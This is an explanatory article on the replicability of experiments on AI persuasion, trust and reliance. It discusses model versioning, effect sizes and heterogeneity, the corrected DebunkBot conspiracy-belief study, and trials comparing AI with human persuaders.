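# Replicability of Human-Participant Studies of AI Persuasion, Trust and Reliance

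## What it means to repeat a study of people using an AI

Experiments on AI persuasion, trust and reliance measure how an AI system affects the people who use it. Researchers have volunteers talk to a chatbot or consult an automated adviser, give a control group something else or nothing, and compare the groups afterwards. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or intend. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. A result is replicable if repeating the study produces it again. In most of psychology that depends on the people and the procedure, but in these experiments it also depends on the AI software, which is often a commercial product that its owner can alter or withdraw between studies.

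In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short written cases, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants said which health service the patient needed, on a scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions led them to that choice. Each person was randomly assigned to use one of three large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or to a control group that could use whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not differ measurably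 in their choice of service.

Another team that wanted to check this result would have to rebuild seven things.

| Part | In the study by Bean and colleagues | Can another team copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot (one fixed, dated version of a model) | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, as three companies served them in August to October 2024 | Only if the provider still offers the version, or if the model is public and someone kept it |
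| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) | Any such text that the researchers' software sent | Yes, given the exact text |
| Interface | A chat window that looked the same for all three models | Yes, with some programming |
| Participants | Adults from the recruitment platform Prolific, in proportions that mirror the UK population | New people of the same kind, though with more experience of chatbots by now |
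| Task | Two of ten written cases per person | Yes, the full texts are public |
| Outcome question | Which service, and which conditions | Yes, the article prints the wording |
| Analysis | A rule for matching free-text answers to doctors' lists, then standard tests | Yes, data and code are public |

So a psychologist can copy nearly all of it from the paper and its files, except the model. GPT-4o is a product name, and the main text of the article gives no date or version for it. A date would help, but OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, decides which versions stay available. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind an answer, which lets a researcher notice a change but not return to the earlier configuration. Llama 3 is better suited to replication because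 Meta published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who saved them can run them again. Even then, according to the guidelines, identical settings do not always yield identical output.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had to change models partway through the research for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They preregistered four experiments on whether people learn to discount an AI adviser that misleads them (that is, they filed a public, dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before seeing the data). By the fourth experiment, OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, so they used a GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025. In that experiment, people went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The change of model doesn't affect this comparison, because both rates come from the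 same experiment. Comparing the 83% with rates from the earlier experiments is riskier, because both the model and the design changed.

Better reporting solves part of this, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model that its owner has switched off. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) presents the GUIDE-LLM checklist, which includes the model's version, the date of access, the exact prompts and any system-wide instructions among the minimum that a paper should state. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026), a study of norms in human-computer interaction, the researchers who took part also wanted the exact model name and version, but expected authors to print only prompts that were central to their claims or hard to engineer.

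### Replication and generalisation

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure, model or measure. A result generalises if it holds for people, models, topics or settings other than those in the study. Running the ten medical cases again with the 2024 models and new British adults would be a direct replication. If a team used a 2026 model instead and found that people now did better than the control group, the 2024 result could still be correct about the 2024 models, but it would have failed to generalise to the newer one. Bean and colleagues anticipated this possibility. They call their figures a lower bound on performance and leave open whether better models will help real users.

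*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction for research that uses LLMs as instruments. It treats variation between runs of one model as a problem of replicability and variation between models as a problem of robustness.

The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because someone has to decide which features of a study its claim is about. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers, gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. Each choice implies a different interpretation of the original finding. The same problem arises with GPT-4o, which Bean and colleagues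 chose as the model the public was most likely to use. A replication needs the old snapshot if their claim is about GPT-4o, but if the claim is about the chatbot that most people use, it needs whichever model fits that description now.

### Effect size, power and exaggeration

To compare a replication with its original, researchers need a common unit. Effect size, written *d*, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread (standard deviation, *s*) of individual scores:

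$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{1} - \bar{x}_{2}}{s}$$

At *d* = 0.30, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. About 62% of the people who used the AI score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the AI had no effect.

Any single experiment only estimates *d*, and the estimate moves about with the luck of who took part. The standard error measures how far it typically moves. With *n* people in each group and a smallish effect, it is roughly

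$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

which for 50 people per group comes to 0.20. By the usual convention an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here about 0.39.

If the true effect is 0.30, an experiment with 50 people per group can reach significance only by overestimating it by at least 0.09. This will happen about 32% of the time, which is the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. If journals publish only the significant results, the average published estimate will be about 0.52, some 70% too large, even if nobody cheated. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of user studies with robots, discusses this bias under its common name, the "winner's curse".

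The winner's curse also leaves the replication with too few participants. A second team that trusts the estimate of 0.52 will calculate that 60 people per group give it an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because the true effect is 0.30, its real chance is a little over a third, and it would need about 175 people per group to reach 80%.

Effects have shrunk this much in large replication projects. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The samples were large enough to give the replications a median power of 99.6% to detect the effects as first reported. The replicators chose only positive results to repeat, and they note that this choice alone would cause some decline.

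### When the true effect varies

So far there has been one true effect. There may be many: a chatbot might move undecided voters more than committed ones, or persuade well on one topic and badly on another. Heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from study to study, beyond what chance in sampling produces. Its usual measure is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects. A relative measure, *I*², gives the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences, with σ standing for the standard error of a typical study:

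$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

*I*² is easy to misread because it depends on sample size. With τ = 0.15 and 50 people per group, *I*² is 36%. With 500 per group it is 85%, even though the true effects differ just as much. τ is more useful for judging a replication.

If true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a τ of 0.15, 95% of settings have a true effect within 1.96 × 0.15 of the mean, or between about 0.01 and 0.59. A team could repeat the study flawlessly, with thousands of people, in a setting where the true effect is 0.01, and find nothing. The replication would appear to have failed, but its result would not contradict the original study, which was right about its own setting.

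A τ of 0.15 lies between two medians reported in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which collected 86 estimates of heterogeneity, mostly from psychology. The median τ was 0.06 when many laboratories ran the same procedure on different populations, and 0.23 when researchers split one population at random among different procedures for testing the same hypothesis. The 0.23 is based on only 11 estimates from two papers. In one of them, *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber and colleagues tested a single question with 45 experimental designs. The standard statistic for variation between results was 181, compared with about 44 expected by chance alone.

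On this evidence, changing a study's procedure affects its result more than changing the participants does, which makes it harder to judge an original study by a conceptual replication. Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how heterogeneity affects the evidence from a single significant result, using a hypothesis with a 30% prior chance of being true and a study with 90% power. Without heterogeneity, a significant result raises that chance to 88.5%. If heterogeneity doubles the effective standard error, the chance that the hypothesis holds on average across settings is 49.2%. None of their estimates comes from varying an AI model, so they don't measure how much a change of model adds to τ.

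### Testing whether two results differ

It is tempting to say that a replication failed because the original was significant and the replication was not. The better test asks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance allows. It divides their difference by its combined standard error:

$$z = \frac{d_{1} - d_{2}}{\sqrt{SE_{1}^2 + SE_{2}^2}}$$

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real difference. Suppose the original study found an effect of 0.52 with 50 people per group (standard error 0.20), and the replication found 0.10 with 200 per group (standard error 0.10). The original effect is clearly significant and the replication effect is far from significant. Yet *z* is 0.42 divided by 0.22, or about 1.9, just below the threshold. If the two studies also took place in different settings with τ = 0.15, the formula has an extra 2τ² under the square root, and *z* drops to about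 1.4.

When the original study is small, its estimate is so imprecise that almost any replication result is compatible with it. A low *z* in this test therefore often means that there is too little data to distinguish the two results, not that they agree. Comparisons within a paper need the same caution. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, with roughly 40 people per group, a consistently helpful AI moved people's confidence 14.0 points more than a half-accurate one (*p* = .026), and the half-accurate one moved it 11.4 points more than a consistently misleading one (*p* = .170). Only the first comparison supported its hypothesis, though the two gaps are nearly the same size.

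Authors who repeat a study often don't compare their result with the original. Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, describe a replication that reported results "consistent with" an earlier experiment on how people read graphs. By their rough estimate, the new effect was *d* = 0.13 and the old one 0.79 or 1.58. Even when people compare carefully, the outcome depends on how they measure success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied 13 measures of success to its replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

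### How often anyone tries

Replications are rare in the fields that study people and machines. Hornbæk and colleagues reviewed 891 papers on human-computer interaction from 2008 to 2010 and found 28 replications, or 3%. Only three repeated the original as closely as possible. The rate was higher in the journal *Human Factors*. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, by Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), surveyed 550 studies from the journal and found that 8.59% of those coded had replication as a stated aim. About three-quarters of those replications shared at least one author with the original, so independent replications were still unusual.

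Replication rates are similar in neighbouring fields. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) counted 63 replications among 2,516 papers (2.5%), and Arefin, Weidner and colleagues (2025) found that under 4% of 2,167 papers on augmented and virtual reality were replications. *The prevalence of replications in psychology* reported a far lower rate, 0.2% of 84,834 articles, but it counted only direct replications.

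All these numbers measure how often researchers try to replicate studies. Nobody appears to have measured how often replications succeed for studies of people using AI. That would require teams willing to rerun every study in a sample chosen without regard to results. The closest existing work tests whether the original analysis can be reproduced. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reran the original code on the original data for papers at the field's main conference that had shared both, and fully reproduced the results of 49% of them. This is not a replication rate, because no new participants were involved.

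Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, doubts that researchers will ever establish a replication rate. Many of these experiments use a custom-built model and interface, which makes them too expensive for outsiders to repeat, and he reports that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read put their data in a public repository. He is drawing on his own reading, mostly of research on decision aids. Experiments with an ordinary chatbot are cheaper to rebuild, but they depend on the chatbot's owner.

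People who write about this literature often cite psychology's replication rate instead. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported that 36% of its replications of 100 studies from three journals' 2008 issues gave a significant result. (The 39% that some authors cite comes from the same project and counts the replicators' own judgements.) That figure describes psychology in 2008, before preregistration and open data became common. It is not an estimate for AI studies in 2026, and it may not even describe psychology now. Clearer Thinking, an organisation, reports in *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* that 10 of its first 12 replications of recent, randomly chosen papers wholly or mostly succeeded. Because there were only 12, the 95% interval around that 83% is wide, from roughly 55% to 95%.

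## A chatbot that argues against conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking with a chatbot for about eight minutes lowered people's belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by roughly 20%, and that the drop lasted at least two months. Earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs had much smaller effects, averaging *g* = 0.16 in a pooled analysis that they cite (*g* is nearly the same measure as *d*). In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello says that the result was four to five times larger than his team had expected, so they re-checked all the data. They still missed some errors, and published a correction in September 2026.

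### The conversation

Study 1 took place in January 2024 with Americans from a paid online research panel. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. They then described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who had no conspiracy theory to describe, rated theirs below 50 or said the summary was inaccurate, which left 774 participants.

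The survey software randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model received the theory, the person's reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing it. Three rounds of messages followed, and the model often wrote hundreds of words at a time. The other 40% had a conversation in the same format about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

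Belief fell by 21.4% among people who had discussed their theory with the chatbot and by 1.0% in the control group. The difference was 16.8 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7; *d* = 1.15). About 27% of the chatbot group ended up below 50, on the doubting side of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

In February and March the researchers ran Study 2 with new participants and a slightly altered procedure, and found a difference of 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7; *d* = 0.79). They also found a difference of 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1; *d* = 0.53) in a sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive.

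### The correction

In June 2026, four months after the study won a prize from the association that publishes *Science*, the journal issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's press summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the authors had learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and problems in the public dataset, which made some of the article's numbers hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the article and the published analysis code applied different screening criteria, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors told the journal about all this in May, and it was unrelated to a critical comment posted online soon after publication. Neither account says who first noticed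 the problems.

In the accepted manuscript, the samples for the two studies add up to 2,327 people, but the number in the abstract is 2,190.

In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files and a revised abstract to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

| | Accepted manuscript, 2024 | Correction, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
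| Sample in Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Sample in Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Number of believers in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044, all with ratings from before and after |
| Reduction in belief | About 20% | About 20% |
| Effect still present | After two months | After two months |

The correction reduced the size of Study 2 by 13% and Study 1 by 3%, but the revised abstract keeps every claim about the effect. The authors told *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction, so they are reliable as rough sizes but not to the decimal place.

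The manuscript says its main result uses robust standard errors, which allow for scores that vary more in one group than in the other, but the corrected analysis follows the original code and uses ordinary ones. This choice should hardly affect whether the effect is real, since both estimates are about ten standard errors from zero. A companion archive in the Zenodo repository contains the code and a detailed list of the changes.

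### Reproducing an analysis and replicating a study

Reproducing a result means getting the published numbers again from the original data, whereas replicating it requires new participants. A study can fail at one and succeed at the other. Some of the numbers in the *Science* article did not reproduce, but this did not indicate whether a new group of believers would change their minds. Even if every number had matched, the result could still have been a fluke, because rerunning the code on the same participants' data would reproduce any chance finding.

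People use "replication" and "reproduction" loosely, including in this case. Retraction Watch writes that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students "reproduced" the result in two new experiments, but new experiments are replications. In the same article, Nyhan wants journals to carry out "full replications" from the authors' data and code before they accept a paper, and those would be reproductions. *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in another way. It is an appendix to a study of a different chatbot, and it reanalyses data from the same participants under a looser exclusion rule. This is useful because it shows readers whether a result depends on the exclusions, but it involves no new participants.

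Errors like those in the conspiracy study are fairly common. The New York Times (2026) reports that SCORE, a large project, reran the original code on the data from 143 social science papers. About 9% of the results were completely different, and another 14% were only roughly the same. If the authors' account of their correction is right, the conspiracy study is one of the milder cases.

### New participants, other models

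The effect has appeared again in several experiments, most of them by the same researchers. Study 2 and the Lucid sample were the first. Later experiments changed the topic or the model, so they count as conceptual replications.

The most informative of them is probably ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study, whose authors include Costello, Pennycook and Rand. The preregistered experiment recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rest were assigned to one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief relative to the controls, and participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. In 2024,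 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had listed as an open question whether models other than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo would do as well. This experiment largely answers that question. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which had AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories, also found that several newer models lowered belief.

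It was also unclear whether the method would work on new theories, which a model has had less chance to learn about. A commentary in *Science* had raised this as a possible limitation, the NZ Herald reported. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment from the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. It gave 789 American adults a five-turn conversation about what had happened, aimed at reducing conspiratorial beliefs about it. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes the latest version of this work, by researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, as showing that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

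There is less independent evidence. The best comes from Nyhan, who had no part in the original study and told Retraction Watch that the result held in his two experiments at Dartmouth College. His statement didn't include a sample size or an effect size, so it supports the existence of the effect but not any estimate of its size.

Meyer and colleagues are also a separate team, but they tested a different approach. Their chatbot borrowed techniques from "street epistemology", a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method was, without debating the belief directly. They tested some of these techniques in isolation, not in whole conversations. If the techniques lower belief, they are a second way of changing minds, but a failure would not count against the claim that counter-evidence changes minds.

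### Visitors to the public website

The original team also put the chatbot on a public website, debunkbot.com, in time for the press coverage of the article. More than 30,000 people visited it within about four months, though most left without finishing. Dollman (*Debunkbot Analysis*, 2025) examined the ratings of those who finished and agreed to share their data. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 17% were more certain and 23% were as certain as before (percentages are rounded).

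The drop in certainty that Dollman reports is not a replication of the original result, although the analysis calls it one and the subtitle begins with the word "Replicating". The website had no control group. Every visitor who described a conspiracy theory argued with the bot about it, so nobody knows how the ratings would have changed without the argument. When people rate the same statement twice, their answers change for many reasons. Someone who rashly put 100 the first time may settle on 85 the second time, and someone else may want to please the bot or annoy it. In a randomised experiment, the control group's answers change for many of the same reasons, so comparing the two groups removes that part of the change.

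The control group from the *Science* study, where belief fell by only 1% to 3%, is a poor comparison for the visitors, who were a very different set of people. They had chosen to visit a page that invited them to test their beliefs against a "conspiracy debunking bot". More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, and 68% leaned towards the Democrats. About a third of respondents used an option to withhold their data, and others were clearly joking. Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to withhold their data are the ones a researcher would most like to study.

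The lack of a control group also means that the 17% who became more certain are not evidence that debunking backfires, since some of them might have become more certain anyway. The 23% whose ratings did not change are a mixed group too. Most of them gave 100, 50 or 0 both times. The people at 0 had no belief to lose, and some of those at 50 may never have moved the slider, which started there.

The website offers a large collection of conversations with unpaid participants. Dollman, who calls the *Science* paper "the real thing" by comparison, plans to use these conversations to study what people believe and how they argue.

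### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

Even within the original article the size of the effect was not stable. The confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 1.5 points for Study 1 and 1.2 for Study 2. By the test for comparing two estimates, the gap of 4.5 points between them gives a *z* of about 2.3, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. (The correction removed more people from Study 2 than from Study 1, so the exact figure may have moved.)

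Between the two studies, the researchers dropped the questionnaire about 15 well-known theories and reworded the question that asked participants for their own. They also blocked pasting to stop participants from using a chatbot to write their answers. Because they always used the latest version of GPT-4, the model changed from gpt-4-1106-preview to gpt-4-0125-preview. Any of these changes could have made the effect smaller, and so could a difference in who signed up. The data can't separate these explanations because everything changed at once, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that included both versions.

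The familiar 20% figure is the fall in belief among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot, before subtracting the fall in the control group, so it doesn't show some of this variation. After subtraction, the fall is about 20% in Study 1 and 16% in Study 2.

The *d* of 1.15 is hard to compare with the earlier average of 0.16 because the two come from different kinds of participants. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who already believed the theory in question, so everyone had a belief that could weaken, and the narrow range of starting scores tends to make *d* larger. Many earlier studies presented counterarguments to people who had never believed the theory. The chatbot may well be much better than older methods, but a fair comparison would test both on the same participants.

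The effect also varied among believers. It was larger among people who trusted institutions and AI. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, it was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The researchers think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, so the average effect among paid volunteers is a poor guide to the chatbot's effect on a search page or a social network.

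The main evidence on whether the effect lasts comes from Study 1, which followed up with participants after ten days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the second follow-up, average belief in the theory changed by only 0.03 points (−2.2 to 2.3). By then, nearly a third of the participants had dropped out. It is reassuring that they had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed and that dropout was equally common in both groups, but people whose belief had returned may still have been more likely to leave.

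The researchers tested this by assuming that everyone missing had gone back to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. But they used a dropout rate of 14%, which is closer to the rate at ten days than at two months. Even if the whole missing third had relapsed completely, about 11 of the 16.8 points would remain. ADL also describes the reduction in antisemitic beliefs as durable. Durability has therefore been replicated, but so far only by researchers from the original team.

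### Why it works

Costello and colleagues think that people changed their minds because the model answered their particular reasons with facts. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. It is harder to show that the facts changed people's minds, because each conversation also contained sympathy, flattery and a great deal of text.

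The same researchers tried to separate these ingredients in *Just the facts*, which gave 1,297 participants one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The effect persisted in most of them. Rand has mentioned a follow-up experiment in which the model gave its corrections "without the niceties", and according to the NZ Herald he said that it worked just as well. That counts against the idea that people were responding to the model's politeness. But each of the eight versions had at most about 160 participants, and a comparison of two groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about *d* = 0.3. The ingredients that made no visible difference may therefore still have contributed to the effect, although the experiment can show that none of them accounted for most of it.

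Two papers give no support to the idea that people are persuaded because they regard a machine as neutral or all-knowing. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which shares authors with the 2024 study, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 955 people by presenting the AI as a human. It made no difference to the result whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person, according to Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. A 2026 preprint on medical topics, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, suggests that being recognised as an AI is a handicap, since according to the rest of its title the chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI.

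A less welcome possibility is a demand effect, in which people change their answers because of what they guess the researchers expect. After being told for eight minutes that a theory is false, someone who sees the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. A control group that chatted about cats and dogs was under no such pressure. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, used a stricter comparison. In two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, some participants had a neutral conversation and others simply read that their claim was incorrect. The simple statement makes the expected answer just as obvious, but the AI's arguments still reduced confidence in the claim by more. Tailoring those arguments to people's values, rather than only to the information behind their claim, made no significant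 difference.

The 2024 study contains some other evidence against a pure demand effect. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered fell by 3.1 points, while it rose by 1.6 in the control group. Another 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model was also instructed to talk them out of it, but their belief did not fall, as it should have if they were only trying to please the researchers. However, this group was so small that its average change could have been almost anywhere from a large drop to a large rise.

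Behavior would be better evidence. In the second half of Study 2, the researchers tried to measure it by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions supported the theory instead. For one participant who believed that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens. Other people rated 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 to oppose the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure. That left them with stated intentions. Participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it, but not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it.

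## Whether AI persuades better than people

The control groups in the conspiracy experiments chatted about pets or firefighters, so those experiments compare a chatbot's arguments with no argument. A person who made the same case might have been just as persuasive. Researchers who have tested AI against human persuaders have reached different conclusions, and it isn't clear whether some were wrong or they were studying different things.

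### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Its 2 × 2 × 3 design varied whether the opponent was another participant or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw six facts about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation), and which of three sets the topic came from, grouped by how strongly people tend to feel about the topics. Software assigned each participant a side to argue, whatever they believed. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and a move towards the opponent's side counted as persuasion.

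The best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This sounds like a win rate, but no participant debated both a human and GPT-4. The number is a translation of an odds ratio. People who debated GPT-4 with personal data had 1.812 times the odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent, compared with people who debated a human without such data, and

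$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

Roughly, if two people, one from each group, started with the same opinion and gave different final ratings, the person who had debated GPT-4 would be the more persuaded 64.4% of the time.

The percentage excludes ties, which could be common on a five-point scale. If half of all such pairs tied, GPT-4 would be ahead in 32% of pairs and the human in 18%. The percentage also doesn't show the size of the change. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further on the 1-to-5 scale than a human did. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% interval for the increase in odds, 26.0% to 160.7%, corresponds to a range of 56% to 72%.

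In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had just been arguing. Part of GPT-4's lead also comes from human opponents failing to prevent this shift.

Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 21.9% compared with a human (interval −16.2% to 77.3%). Converted to a probability, this is 55% (46% to 64%). The data are equally compatible with a small human lead and a substantial AI lead, although Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on a par with humans here.

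The article originally also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, corrected a calculation error, changing the *P* value to 0.07, and withdrew the claim. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal data than without, but the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%.

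The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal data more effectively than humans did. The published intervals give a *z* of about 1.95 for that difference, right at the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

Other evidence on personal data is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recall in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that tailoring written political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive, but they warn against concluding that tailoring can't work. In a later experiment with nineteen models, personalisation had a small effect.

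The main result looks stable across versions of the paper. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reported increases of 81.7% with personal data and 21.3% without, from 820 participants. The final sample adds 80 people to those 820, so the two sets of numbers were bound to be close, and their similarity is weak evidence that the result is stable. The preprint is still useful to a replicator because it specifies the model snapshot, gpt-4-0613.

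### A quiz with money at stake

The humans in those debates had little reason to try hard, since everyone received the same fee of about three dollars. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for success. In their study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and a reward for correct ones. During the quiz, 354 of them chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

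Quiz takers chose the answer Claude pushed 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6) corresponds to a *d* of about 0.38. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), possibly because people working alone already chose the right answer 70.2% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

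Claude's lead also depended on the length of the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people who had confidently resisted one such attempt complied less afterwards. Claude's lead would probably have been larger in a five-question quiz and might have disappeared in a much longer one.

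The same team ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference was not significant (*p* = .073), and its confidence interval, from roughly −0.3 to 6.7 points, includes both no lead and a lead almost as large as Claude's. DeepSeek was significantly better than humans at persuading quiz takers to choose wrong answers. However, the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so the two sets of quiz takers may have differed.

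An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The version with the DeepSeek result has a title about "when" and "why" the models are more persuasive, instead of the general claim that they are.

### Two hundred people on Telegram

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no difference between AI and human persuaders. In their main experiment, conducted entirely in Hebrew, 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either discussed the questions live on the messaging app Telegram or read short paragraphs about them. Half the participants had a human partner or writer and half had a GPT-4 bot, and everyone knew which. Participants changed 23.6% of their answers after talking to a person and 19.2% after talking to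 the bot. Those who read paragraphs changed 21.2% of their answers if a person had written them and 18.4% if the bot had.

With 50 people per condition, this experiment could have detected only a large difference. The published intervals imply that the true gap in live discussion could be from 20 points in favour of humans to 12 in favour of the bot. If each person's five answers are treated as independent, which is generous, the range narrows to 12 points in favour of humans to 3 in favour of the bot. The researchers also ran a Bayesian test, which weighs the evidence for "no difference" against the evidence for a difference. They read it as favouring "no difference" by about 3.4 to 1 in live discussion, which is modest support.

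Havin and Kleinman also used a different measure. They counted every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's view, and had no control group that answered twice without persuasion in between. People changed their answers more often when they initially disagreed with their partner, so persuasion probably caused some of the changes. Still, finding that people changed as many answers with a bot as with a person is weaker than finding that the bot was as persuasive.

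How the bot wrote also matters. It was instructed to use concise, everyday language, and a second model then summarised each message and rephrased it in the participant's style. Salvi and colleagues had similarly told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and it wrote less than the human debaters. But in the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14.

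### Twelve estimates and three explanations

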